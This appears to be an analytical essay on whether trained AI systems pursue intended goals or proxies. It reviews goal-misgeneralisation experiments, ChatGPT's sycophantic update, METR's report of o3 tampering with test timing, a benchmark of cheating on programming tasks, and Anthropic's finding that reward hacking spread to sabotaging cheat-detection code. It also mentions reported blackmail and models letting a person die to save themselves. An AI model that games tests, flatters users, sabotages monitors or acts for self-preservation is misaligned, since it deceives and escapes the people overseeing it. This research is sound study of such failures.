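*The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares the appeal to evolution with estimating a particular war's casualties from the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people. This may be reasonable before the war starts, but absurd once reports arrive from the front. By the same reasoning, evolution might have been a fair guide to AI in 2005, but we can now study AI.

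Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, make this their main complaint against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The closest thing to evidence they find is a list in the book's online companion of six kinds of behaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares think show models steering in "alien directions". Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed. In a scenario Anthropic invented, several models let a person die to save themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok praised Hitler's ideas, ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and chatbots drove some users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviours are recognisably human and rare, and that models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI found and corrected problems.

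One reader remarked that human-like motives can still be dangerous, since a person with vast power and selfish aims would also be a threat. Whether developers intended a motive matters more than how strange it is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings in home-made cookies of planning to poison the office. But nobody has trained the coworker on millions of examples to look generous, and we know far more about why people bake.

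They also argue that a theory can't be tested if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. It is fair to ask for predictions about current systems, but polite conversation is not a useful test, because a model that cares about users and one that cares about ratings would both be polite. As with the warbler and the cuckoo, the informative cases are those where doing the intended task and getting the highest score require different behavior.

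### What trained systems pursue when goals come apart

Researchers created such cases in simple games in 2021 and 2022. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a game in which it ran through obstacles to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In another game, the agent scored by opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent collected far more than it could use.

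Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could learn the order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that went in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept losing points.

These results support the proxy reading. The agents behaved as if they were maximising their scores until conditions changed, and then kept following something that had previously gone with high scores. This behaviour can be explained without supposing that they searched through plans to meet an explicit objective, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires. The agents were tiny by present standards and had no concept of a developer's intentions. Placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the first agent much more likely to go for it, which supports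 Pope's point that developers can correct a proxy that selection would not have corrected.

Language models do have the concept, and some cases involving them are harder. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered people. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Since the ratings helped produce the flattery, the case supports the as-if reading, with "approval" in place of fitness. It doesn't show whether the model was trying to win approval or had just learned a habit of praising people.

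Cheating on programming tests is more revealing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the tests it was supposed to pass. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it interfered with the test's timing. It cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of tasks and in 8 of 1,087 attempts at another. METR thought this was largely because the model could see exactly how the scoring worked in the first set. METR also asked o3 ten times whether the user would want this kind of cheating, and it answered no each time.

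So ignorance of the intended task can't explain the cheating, although ignorance might explain why a warbler feeds a cuckoo. The model also used information about the scoring to decide what to do, which partly fits the intentional reading. But it represented the test in front of it, and METR's evaluations were not training, so a high score changed none of the model's weights. A model that cheats in such a test may be pursuing "pass the test", which was correlated with reward in training, much as people eat sugar that no longer serves their fitness.

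Later in 2025, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues published a set of programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. A model pursuing only the user's stated request should have passed almost none. But the pass rate varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, which is hard to explain if the model had a single fixed desire to satisfy whatever graded it.

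Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that models that earn the same score can also have quite different motives. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where these methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways, and in 12 per cent of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. Both models had learned to exploit the same tests, so the reward alone did not determine their other behaviour.

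Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) considers models that aim at the selection criterion itself. It borrows the term "fitness" from biology for whatever helps a pattern of motivation survive training and reach deployment. A *reward-seeker* wants a high reward on its current task, but a model might instead want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want developers to deploy it regardless of its reward. All of these motivations would produce good scores in training, just as a person who wanted descendants and one who wanted copies of their genes might raise equally large families. They carry different risks, because a model that cares only about its current reward has less reason to plan for the period after training than one that wants to be deployed.

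The essay's claim that signs of motivations like reward-seeking are starting to appear is a judgement, not a measurement. A stronger experiment would use a situation where the different goals lead to different actions. For instance, researchers could tell a model that nobody will record its score on a task, but leave the test in place. If cheating takes effort, a reward-seeker should stop, while a model with a habit of passing tests should keep cheating. The experiment works only if the model believes what it is told, and models trained on text about such experiments may not.
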